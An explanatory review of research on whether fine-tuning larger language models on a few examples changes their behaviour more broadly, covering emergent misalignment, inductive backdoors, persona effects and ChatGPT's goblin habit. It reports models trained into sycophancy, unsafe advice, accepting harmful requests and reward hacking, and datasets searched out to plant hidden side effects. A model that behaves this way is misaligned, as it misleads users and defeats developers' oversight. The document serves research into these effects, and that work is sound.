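# Model size and how broadly fine-tuning on a few examples generalises

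## What it means for a few examples to change a model everywhere

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a tone, a skill or a rule of conduct, but the change sometimes also appears in conversations unrelated to the examples. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were still the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

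Several reports also claim that when a very large model and a much smaller one are fine-tuned on the same small dataset, the large model changes its behaviour across unrelated conversations, while the smaller one changes only on prompts close to the training examples. This claim is harder to test than it sounds, because "learned", "transferred" and "larger" each have more than one meaning.

### What fine-tuning changes

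A language model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight or parameter, and model size usually means the number of weights. During pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text through the network, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a "base model". Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights again, typically on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants.

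The two stages differ enormously in scale. Leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and learned from tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's account of its training experiments. A fine-tuning set can be thirty short dialogues. Rewriting a trillion numbers for so little material seems wasteful, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In place of each weight matrix W the model uses

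W′ = W + γBA,

where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the cheapest setting, B is a single column and A a single row, and together they hold 8,192. For a whole model of 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 LoRA comes to about 3 million. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

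Neither method has a mechanism for confining the change to one topic. The model uses the same weights to answer questions about email as it does for questions about Roman history, and it uses LoRA's added matrices in processing every prompt.

### Why untrained prompts move too

A toy model with two weights shows how training on one prompt can change the output on another. Its output is the first weight times a prompt's first feature, plus the second weight times the second feature. A prompt about email has the features (1, 1), one about phone calls has (1, 0) and one about poetry has (1, −1). The smallest weight change that raises the output on the email prompt by 1 adds 0.5 to each weight. This also raises the output on the phone prompt by 0.5, though the model wasn't trained on it, and leaves the output on the poetry prompt unchanged. Although all three prompts use the same weights, training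 on one affects another only if both respond to the same combination of weight changes.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a general version of this. For any prompt one can list how much the output would change for a tiny change in each weight; that list is the prompt's gradient. Training on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely along combinations of those examples' gradients. Suppose that prompts from elsewhere are, on average, sensitive to movement in every one of those directions, with a minimum sensitivity κ. Then the average squared change in the model's outputs on those other prompts is at least proportional to

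(κr / σ)²,

where r is the distance between the model's original answers and the training targets, and σ is the most that outputs on the training examples respond to a change in the weights. Keeping the weights close to their starting point does not remove this lower bound.

The theorem gives conditions under which a local edit must change a model's behaviour elsewhere, even if the model has weights to spare. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so any effect of size would have to come through the sensitivities, and experiments would be needed to show whether there is one. The result assumes training on squared error with small weight changes, and the guarantee weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Awasthi and colleagues checked it on linear and simple non-linear models, which are much simpler than a chatbot.

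### How this differs from examples in a prompt

A developer can also put the thirty examples into the prompt. The model then uses them without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel remarked that what a model learns this way is "destroyed with each instance". The next conversation starts from the original model.

A fine-tuned model uses its changed weights in every conversation, so the effect of fine-tuning can persist even when the prompt tells the model to behave differently. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to accept harmful requests. They did this without a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer can place before the user's message. Acceptance rose from 0% to 100%. When they then added a system prompt telling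 the model to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them. A system prompt didn't fully override the original weights either. When told to accept harmful requests, the original model accepted 76.1% of them, compared with 100% after fine-tuning.

### How many examples, how well learned, how far spread

Reports of broad change from small datasets often run together three quantities that can vary separately.

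Estimates differ on how many examples a model needs before it shows a behaviour on new prompts of the kind it trained on, because the things to be learned differ. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models of every family and size reached near-perfect scores on artificial languages given enough examples, such as 512. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, say that good generalisation usually takes hundreds to thousands of examples. Yet Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used only 50 demonstrations to strengthen traits such as power-seeking. A plausible reason is that a pretrained model can already produce power-seeking answers and only has to become more likely to give them, whereas an invented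 grammar is new to it.

The in-domain rate measures how strongly a model learned the behaviour. It is the share of responses that show the behaviour on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. Fine-tuning on thirty examples may produce an in-domain rate of 95% in one model and 60% in another, depending on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the model itself.

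How far the behaviour transfers is a matter of its out-of-domain rate, the share of responses that show it, or something related, on prompts of other kinds. This rate cannot be read on its own, because it tends to rise and fall with the in-domain rate. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medical advice, and tested them in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. For each pair of fields the results fell close to a line,

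Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a step from 95% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 54%. The slope β is how much transfer increases with each step of learning. Models from different families fell on roughly the same line, so a model could show little transfer because it had learned little. But all five models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the line might not hold for models a hundred times larger.

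Other kinds of prompt can differ from the training examples in topic, or only in system prompt. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the shift produced by politically slanted conversations shrank as questions moved away from politics, though it still affected a test of gender bias. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a model's goblin metaphors to rewards that the company had applied only under a "Nerdy" personality prompt. As training went on, the metaphors increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. This training used reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats what earns a high score, and it involved far more than a handful of examples.

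Zhao and colleagues measure how far a trained behaviour spreads by taking its rate under the training prompt and subtracting its average rate under other system prompts. A high score means narrow learning. They trained the same behaviours under 15 different system prompts, and the scores varied widely within a single model, so model size cannot explain the variation. "You are a helpful assistant" was one of the prompts from which a behaviour spread far.

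Hunter and colleagues measured how training one trait affected 23 others. Across fine-tuning and prompting methods, the typical side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended one (a median ratio of 0.27). Some of this was "drift", a characteristic shift that appeared whichever trait they trained. A study therefore needs a matched control: a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless versions of the same examples. Without one, researchers may mistake the general effects of fine-tuning for transfer of the lesson.

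### What "larger" can mean

Model size is usually measured by total parameters, but many current models use only a fraction of them at a time. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts models, in which layers contain many sub-networks, or experts, and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 31.7 billion parameters in total but only about 3.3 billion active per token, because each expert layer routes a token to six of its 128 experts. It has about four times as many total parameters as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model but uses less than half as many per token. This difference could directly affect transfer, because prompts on unrelated topics share fewer weights than the total suggests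 if they go to different experts.

Larger models are usually pretrained on more text and are usually more capable, but neither is always true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from model size alone. Developers also train small models on the outputs of stronger, usually larger ones, which is called distillation, so a recent small model may outperform an older large one.

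Models from different developers tend to differ in several of these ways at once. The 9-billion- and 120-billion-parameter models that Hunter and colleagues tested come from different families. Early studies that found fine-tuning generalised less well than in-context learning had a similar problem, because they compared models of different sizes. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* repeated the comparison with models of equal size, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and found that the two methods generalised similarly. A clean test of the claim about size would use models from one family that share pretraining data and later training and differ only in parameter count.

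### An invented example

Suppose a large model and a small one both reply that they have sent an email when a user asks them to, although neither can send email. (OpenAI fixed a real case of this kind with about thirty examples.) The developer writes 30 English dialogues in which the assistant states that it cannot send email and offers to draft the message instead, then trains both models on them under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Before training, each model states its limits in 5% of responses on every test. The table gives three invented outcomes of the training, as the percentage of responses that correctly state the limit.

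| Test | Broad | Narrow | Weakly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New email requests in English (in-domain) | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Other missing abilities, such as calling a taxi | 80% | 15% | 39% |
| Email requests in Spanish | 90% | 45% | 57% |
| Email requests under a "strict tutor" system prompt | 85% | 20% | 47% |

If the large model produced the broad column and the small model the narrow one, the simple version of the claim about size would hold. Both models would have learned the email lesson equally well, but only the large one would apply it to taxis.

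Now suppose the small model produced the weakly learned column. Both models then sit on one line of the kind that Mukherjee and colleagues found. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.47, the large model's in-domain rate of 95% predicts 80% on taxis, and the small model's 60% predicts 39%. Training the small model for longer might close this gap, although the two taxi figures alone would look like evidence for the claim. The subtraction that Zhao and colleagues use for system prompts, extended to all three of the lower rows, also puts the weakly learned column close to the broad one, with narrowness scores of 12 and 10 points, compared with 68 for the narrow column.

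A model can also do well on one row and badly on another. If it scores well in Spanish but badly on taxis, it has learned something about email but nothing general about its own limits. A real version of the experiment should also test things the model *can* do. If the model starts to say that it cannot translate a paragraph, the training has generalised too far, and a high score on taxis would be weaker evidence that it has learned what its limits are.

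### Three views of the difference

One view is that size itself makes fine-tuning generalise more broadly, because a larger model represents what different situations have in common, so a lesson learned from examples about email also applies to taxis. Others think the cause is something that varies with size, such as how strongly the model learned the examples or the context in which it trained, and they expect the difference between small and large models to shrink once those factors are equal. A more sceptical view is that fine-tuning mostly stores narrow associations in models of every size, so broad change from a few examples would be an exception that needs its own explanation.

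## The view that larger models generalise further from small datasets

On this view, a small model fine-tuned on thirty examples about email learns a rule about email, while a large model learns a broader rule about its own limits from the same examples. If this is right, the large model should still generalise further when both models show the trained behaviour equally often on email tasks, and the gap in generalisation should widen as models grow.

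Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this view. Such a test would involve fine-tuning models of different sizes from one family, including a very large one, on the same few dozen examples until all had learned them equally well, and then asking them unrelated questions. The evidence is indirect and comes from a 2021 experiment, developers' accounts of their own models, studies of narrower tasks, and reports that emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task) is more common in larger models.

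The closest recent experiment gives the view little support. Hunter and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and a 120-billion-parameter model on 50 examples per trait. In both, the side effects they measured were about a quarter the size of the intended change. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 whether they grouped the runs by method, model or direction of change. If the larger model had generalised much more broadly, its ratio should have been higher. However, the two models come from different families, and other differences between them could hide an effect of size as easily as create an apparent one. The ratio also measures only how far training on one trait moves other traits, such as power-seeking after training on claims of sentience. Training could affect the larger model's behaviour on many more topics without changing the ratio.

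### Eighty questions and answers

The oldest experiment is also the closest to a direct test. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 80 questions and answers. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten were on topics GPT-3 had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer wrote the answers to fit positions the researchers had set in advance, for example that standards of beauty are subjective. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reports that the whole set was about 120 kilobytes and GPT-3's original training text was 570 gigabytes, which is roughly five million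 times as large.

The test had 40 questions on eight sensitive topics, including violence, health and terrorism. Each model answered every question three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the stated positions, without knowing which model had written it. Solaiman and Dennison compared the results with those of the original models and of control models they had fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

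The models trained on the 80 answers scored higher than both, and their ratings rose with model size. On an automated measure of toxicity, the largest model was the most toxic of the original models but the least toxic of the fine-tuned ones. The control models fell in between, so good prose alone accounted for part of the improvement.

Most of this was some kind of transfer, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. Size may also have mattered outside the question-and-answer format. Given the opening words of a sentence about Muslims, the smaller fine-tuned models still produced words associated with terrorism, while the largest no longer did.

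The experiment has three weaknesses as evidence about size. First, all the test questions were on the sensitive topics, and none measured how well each model had learned to answer the broad kind of question that made up most of the training set. The largest model may have scored highest because it learned the examples best, and it could have generalised no further than a small model that had learned them equally well. Second, the training differed by size. The 125-million-parameter model had a learning rate ten times that of the largest, and it processed eight examples at a time while the others processed four, so it made about 20 weight updates and they made about 40. Developers commonly adjust such settings to model size, but doing so meant that the models differed in more than size. Third, the largest model was the most toxic before fine-tuning and so had the most room to improve, while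 a very small model of that generation could not always write an answer coherent enough for a rater to identify its position.

The control was also not matched to the fine-tuning data. The 80 examples taught the model to answer questions, which the control's encyclopaedia passages didn't, so some of the gain may have come from the format. Despite these problems, the study covered a wider range of model sizes than almost any later one, and its models came from one family.

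### Thirty examples in an early ChatGPT

The best-known anecdote comes from John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led its post-training at the time. In the 2024 interview, Patel asked him for the strongest evidence he had seen of a model generalising beyond its training. Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. His team wrote a small number of examples, "something like 30", in which the model explained that it lacked the ability, and mixed them with the rest of the training data. The correction extended to many abilities the examples had not mentioned.

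Schulman also said that a model fine-tuned only on English conversations behaves well in Spanish too, and that one fine-tuned only on text gives reasonable answers about images. He explained the first case by saying that the model settles on a helpful persona, which carries over between languages.

Earlier in the conversation, he said that with enough data a developer can get a weaker model to do almost anything, but may have to put a lot of effort into each skill. He expected that a stronger model might do the right thing with no training data for it. This is close to the strong form of the view, and it comes from someone who had trained many such models. But he was speaking from memory, was unsure how many examples there were, and didn't compare models of different sizes. The thirty examples might have worked just as well in a model a tenth as large. The lesson may also have been unusually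 easy, since any model trained on text about chatbots has plenty of material about what software can and can't do.

### Comparisons on narrower tasks

Several studies vary model size under controlled conditions, though they measure skill at a task instead of behaviour in conversation. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* gave Meta's OPT models only 16 labelled examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-domain test used the same task with sentence pairs built to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor paid the actor" does not imply "the actor paid the doctor", though the words are the same. Fine-tuned models kept improving on this test as size increased towards 30 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as a 30-billion-parameter model that had the examples in its prompt.

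So a larger model can learn a more robust rule from a few examples. But this generalisation is narrow, because both tests use the same question about pairs of sentences. A model could do well on both without changing how it answers anything else.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes an earlier experiment that fine-tuned five models, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions. Performance on kinds of task absent from the training improved substantially at 68 and 137 billion parameters but fell at 8 billion and below. The paper suggests that learning the 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. If so, the result has little bearing on fine-tuning on thirty examples, which would not fill even a small model's capacity. The experiment also predates the much better small models of recent years.

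Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned four Qwen3 models, of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, using the same settings for each. They then tested the models on other subjects. The largest model improved broadly, the middle two improved less, and the smallest barely improved or got worse.

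The difference in gains between the two larger models varied by test. On a programming test, the 14-billion-parameter model went from 37.5% to 55.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter model went from 29.1% to only 31.0%. On graduate-level science questions, they gained 19 and 9 points respectively. But on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly more (14 points against 13).

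Ren and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because the stronger models learned methods they could use on other subjects, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that fails, while the weaker ones mostly copied the length of the solutions. The smallest model's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also made little progress in mathematics and so had little to transfer.

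They also caution against equating capability with parameter count. When they trained models on solutions to an arithmetic game, Qwen3-14B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 77.8% to 91.5%. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model from another family that started out weaker, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

Twenty thousand examples is far more than thirty, although Ren and colleagues got most of the improvement in the 14-billion-parameter model from 2,500. The model carries over a method of reasoning that is useful in any subject where one can check an answer. A change in manner or honesty might generalise through a different mechanism.

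### Equal on familiar experiments, unequal on new ones

None of the comparisons so far separates how well a model learned its training examples from how broadly it generalised. Oh and Gobet (2026) come closer to doing so in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments to predict what people would choose, such as which of two gambles a participant would take. Their main comparison covers eight models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

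They score each prediction in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. If a model gives probability *p* to the choice the participant made, its score is −ln *p*, and lower is better. The score is 0.11 nats if the model gives that choice a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it gives 50%.

For new participants in experiments from the training set, the eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats, a range of 0.028. The best model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 60%, and the worst gave it 58%. On 18 experiments that were not in the training set, the scores ran from 0.788 to 1.033 nats, a range of 0.244 before rounding. Larger models were clearly better there, with the best model typically giving the actual choice 45% and the worst 36%.

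The view predicts this pattern. All eight models learned the training experiments about equally well, so weak learning can't explain why the small ones did worse on new experiments. A researcher who tested the models only on familiar experiments would have concluded that size made hardly any difference.

The trouble is that larger models were already better before any fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet estimated how many nats a model gains from being ten times larger:

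| Advantage of a tenfold larger model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, familiar experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

On new experiments, fine-tuning helped the smaller models slightly more than the larger ones, by 0.014 nats in the Qwen3 family and 0.032 nats in Llama 3 for each tenfold difference in size. This reduced the larger models' initial advantage but did not eliminate it.

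Supporters of the view could reply that a larger share of what the larger models learned may have carried over to new experiments. The smaller models gained far more than the larger ones on familiar experiments, by 0.048 and 0.151 nats, because they had more to learn, but this extra gain nearly vanished on new experiments. This reading is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the headline comparison of 0.028 with 0.244 suggests, and it is based on millions of choices.

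### Bird names and goblins

The strangest cases of broad change come from fine-tuning big commercial models on tiny datasets, which may be why so many people associate the effect with size. Betley and colleagues used LoRA to train GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for three passes over 208 examples, in which every prompt asked for a bird species. The resulting model answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example saying that the US has 38 states.

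They explain this by comparing two things that the model could have learned: to behave as though it is the nineteenth century in every conversation (broad), or to do so only when someone asks about birds (narrow). In Bayesian terms,

P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = [P(data | broad) / P(data | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)].

Every training prompt was about birds, so both possibilities fit the data equally well and the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The outcome then depends on the second ratio, which compares how plausible the two possibilities were to begin with. Pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and probably none who sound Victorian only when discussing birds. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation after the fact, and they doubt that a general theory for predicting such effects will be easy to find.

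Model size could affect that second ratio. A larger model might connect the telegraphs, bird names and 38 states of the nineteenth century more strongly, and so be more likely to learn the broad reading. The experiment can't confirm this, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1, and Betley and colleagues repeated selected experiments on open models to rule out a quirk of GPT-4.1, not to test the effect of size.

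Small models can show effects of the same kind. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets of about 150 examples that look like ordinary training data but change one of eight behaviours unrelated to their content, such as whether the model adopts a nineteenth-century persona. They found 6,575 such datasets for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. After training on one of these, which consisted of everyday questions and answers, the model began to apologise repeatedly when criticised.

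Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five other models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. The side effect appeared in all five models in 72% of cases, and in 85% of cases for the nineteenth-century persona. Fine-tuning can therefore change small models' behaviour outside the training examples.

The view may still hold in a weaker form, in which an ordinary dataset, picked without any search, is more likely to change a large model broadly than a small one. Ye and colleagues counted any statistically significant rise above a model's usual rate, but many of the rises were modest, and some vanished when the researchers repeated the training. More importantly, they had selected their datasets because the datasets worked on a small model, whereas Betley and colleagues wrote their bird names by hand. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the side effect for 82% of the datasets, but Ye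 and colleagues never searched for data that would change a model of that size, so the figure can't confirm or rule out the weaker view.

The clearest case from a deployed product is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which spread beyond the "Nerdy" prompt it was trained under but remained mostly within it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers is proportionally the same as one from 8% to 16%. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other conversations.

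Part of the leak probably came from copying through training data rather than from generalisation. OpenAI describes a loop in which answers from the rewarded model went into the fine-tuning data for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. This kind of copying would spread a habit in a model of any size. OpenAI did not compare model sizes, and Zhao and colleagues have since produced the effect in a model with only 8 billion parameters by training it to mention goblins under a single system prompt.

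### Whether needing fewer examples means transferring further

A common argument for the view starts from sample efficiency, the number of examples that a model needs in order to learn something. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that as models grow exponentially, the number of examples needed for the same change in behaviour should fall linearly. That amounts to

n ≈ a − b · log N,

where *n* is the number of examples, *N* is the number of parameters, and *a* and *b* are constants. They extrapolated this from models that had all trained on the same 80 examples. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since at some size *n* reaches zero. A model of that size would already behave as desired.

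Even if the trend is real over some range, it concerns the in-domain rate, not transfer. A large model might learn from five examples that it cannot send email and still promise to call a taxi, while a small model might need two hundred examples but then get both right. If both models lie on one of the lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found, the more efficient model is further along it after thirty examples, and more examples would let the small model catch up.

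The psychology models show that how easily a model learns its training tasks is a poor guide to how it will do on other tasks. On familiar experiments, a larger LoRA made up for a smaller model. Qwen3-0.6B with a rank-64 LoRA scored 0.513 nats, and Qwen3-14B, which has 23 times as many parameters, scored 0.516 with a rank-4 LoRA. But when Oh and Gobet trained all eight models at rank 16, models with similar scores on familiar experiments had very different scores on new ones.

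Whether efficiency and transfer go together depends on why the larger model needs fewer examples. Schulman expected better models to need less data partly because they could draw on abilities they already had. If a model already has a general idea of its own limits, the examples only have to get it to apply that idea, and this should affect taxis as well as email. Efficiency and transfer would then have the same cause. But a large model may also need fewer examples because it memorises faster, which could just as well produce a narrow rule about email.

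The broad and narrow readings of the bird-name data predict the same answer to every bird prompt, so a thousand more bird prompts would favour neither. Those extra examples would only help move the model away from its ordinary modern persona. Adding a few questions on other subjects, with ordinary modern answers, would favour the narrow reading, because the broad reading doesn't fit them.

Testing whether size matters here would require measuring how strongly models of different sizes favour the broad reading before training starts. Betley and colleagues point to one way to measure this. In an earlier study of models trained on harmful medical advice, the narrow version of the behaviour took a larger change to the weights than the broad version, for the same fit to the training data. If that difference grew with parameter count within a single model family, it would give the view a mechanism,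 which it currently lacks.

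## The view that size stands in for how the model was trained

A large model and a small one trained on the same thirty examples usually differ in more than size. Their developers may have used different learning rates or given them different earlier training, and one model may have learned the lesson better. On this view, such differences account for most of the gap in generalisation, and a small model would change just as broadly if it learned the lesson equally well under the same conditions.

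Most of the support for this view comes from the linear relationship Mukherjee and colleagues found between in-domain and out-of-domain rates, and from Zhao and colleagues' experiments with different system prompts.

### One line for five models

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture. Their unsafe training sets contained confident bad advice on medicine or extreme sports, such as that a novice skateboarder should start on stairs without protective gear. In the sycophantic sets, the assistant agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. Every run used at least 2,048 examples. The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸, far too low to teach a model much, to 10⁻².

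Another language model then classified each answer as showing the behaviour, not showing it, or incoherent. For each pair of training and test fields, the researchers fitted one straight line on the probit scale to the runs of all five models. The line explained 97% of the variation in out-of-domain rates (R²) when models were trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, and at least 90% in all 14 pairs in the main analysis. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data mostly moved a model along the line.

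These fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the runs go from almost no learning to almost complete learning, and any two measures that rise with training will line up fairly well over such a range. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. The median R² was then 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's average. OLMo-3 was the clearest exception. When it trained on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

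The pattern also holds under a stricter rubric from earlier work on emergent misalignment. That rubric lowered the highest in-domain rate for medical advice from 98% to 25%, but the relation to do-it-yourself advice remained nearly linear.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on risky financial advice. They found that misalignment on unrelated questions generally rose as the model's error on the training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules to reduce this broad misalignment without raising the error, but none made a meaningful difference. This suggests that the link between fitting the training data and becoming broadly misaligned is hard to break within a model of that size, though it doesn't show that a smaller model would be equally misaligned at the same error.

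### How two models on one line can look different in kind

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It is the inverse of Φ(z), the share of the curve that lies below z. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(50%) = 0. Likewise, Φ⁻¹(90%) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(99%) ≈ 2.33.

Suppose that for some pair of fields the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1.5 (both numbers are invented):

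out-of-domain rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate) − 1.5).

To use the formula, convert the in-domain rate to a position on the curve, subtract 1.5 and convert back.

| In-domain rate | Position on the curve | Position minus 1.5 | Out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.50 | 7% |
| 90% | 1.28 | −0.22 | 41% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 1.59 | 94% |

We can picture training as pushing the model towards a behaviour, which appears on a given prompt only if the push exceeds that prompt's threshold. If the thresholds follow a bell curve and average 1.5 units higher outside the training field, the result is the formula above.

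Suppose a small model reaches an in-domain rate of 90% and a large one 99%, high enough that both seem to have learned the behaviour. On prompts from the other field, the small model shows it 41% of the time and the large one 80%, so the large model seems to generalise more broadly. But both follow the same formula, and the small model would also reach 80% there if further training raised its in-domain rate to 99%.

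This also makes it difficult to compare models "at equal learning". On the 256 medical-advice test prompts that Mukherjee and colleagues used, a model with a true rate of 99% will fail on two or three, and one with a true rate of 99.9% will usually fail on none. The two scores would look almost identical, but the formula gives out-of-domain rates of 80% and 94%. Matching models at a middling rate, such as 70%, would be safer because a small measurement error matters less there.

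### Training only some of the layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In further runs, Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest, and this did change the slope. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of fields with unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Other settings had much less effect; for example, switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the slope by at most 0.13 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

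Because the intercepts could also differ, the researchers compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points. Across all 1,450 pairs, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points, but many of those runs had learned too little to transfer anything. In the 376 pairs where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

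So two copies of one model can learn a lesson about equally well and apply it very differently elsewhere. A fine-tuning method that reaches different layers in different models could therefore produce a gap that looks like an effect of size. This may have happened in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark showed no clear relation between size and emergent misalignment. In the least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA left part of the network untrained in 48 of 64 layers.

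The choice of layers made little difference to sycophancy, which appeared about as often in other fields as in the training field. The choice does matter for unsafe advice, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why.

### The persona that a training prompt calls up

Zhao and colleagues propose a Persona Hierarchy Model, in which an assistant model's default persona, the helpful character it takes on without a system prompt, also influences its answers under every other prompt. In their account, fine-tuning changes what all the personas share if the training prompt calls up something close to the default, so the behaviour spreads. If the prompt calls up a very different character, fine-tuning mainly changes that character.

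To test it, they measured how far each system prompt was from the default before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, recorded its internal activity at the end of each input, and averaged the results into one vector per prompt. The distance between two prompts was the cosine distance between their vectors, which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction.

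They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, sycophancy, shorter reasoning, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. With 15 training prompts for each behaviour, this made 120 fine-tuned models. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the learning tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

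A correlation like this could have some other cause, so they also tested the effect of moving a prompt closer to the default. Under a "playful mentor" prompt, they trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the prompt's distance from the default from 0.022 to 0.001. They then taught the model reward hacking under the same prompt. The gap between its rate of hacking under that prompt and its average rate under others was 18.5 percentage points without the earlier training, and about zero with it. The gap narrowed in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried.

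Some of that narrowing may come from the extra training. To check this, the researchers trained the model to answer under one unrelated prompt as it would under another. This barely changed the playful mentor's distance from the default, but the sycophancy gap still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points, while the reward hacking gap rose. Moving the playful mentor to the default reduced the sycophancy gap much further, to 5.6 points.

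They could also make a broad change narrow. When they taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt. This time the model mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under others.

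*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some evidence that fine-tuning works through a persona the model already has. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training data shared a persona-like pattern that was present in the model before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern from the network's activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

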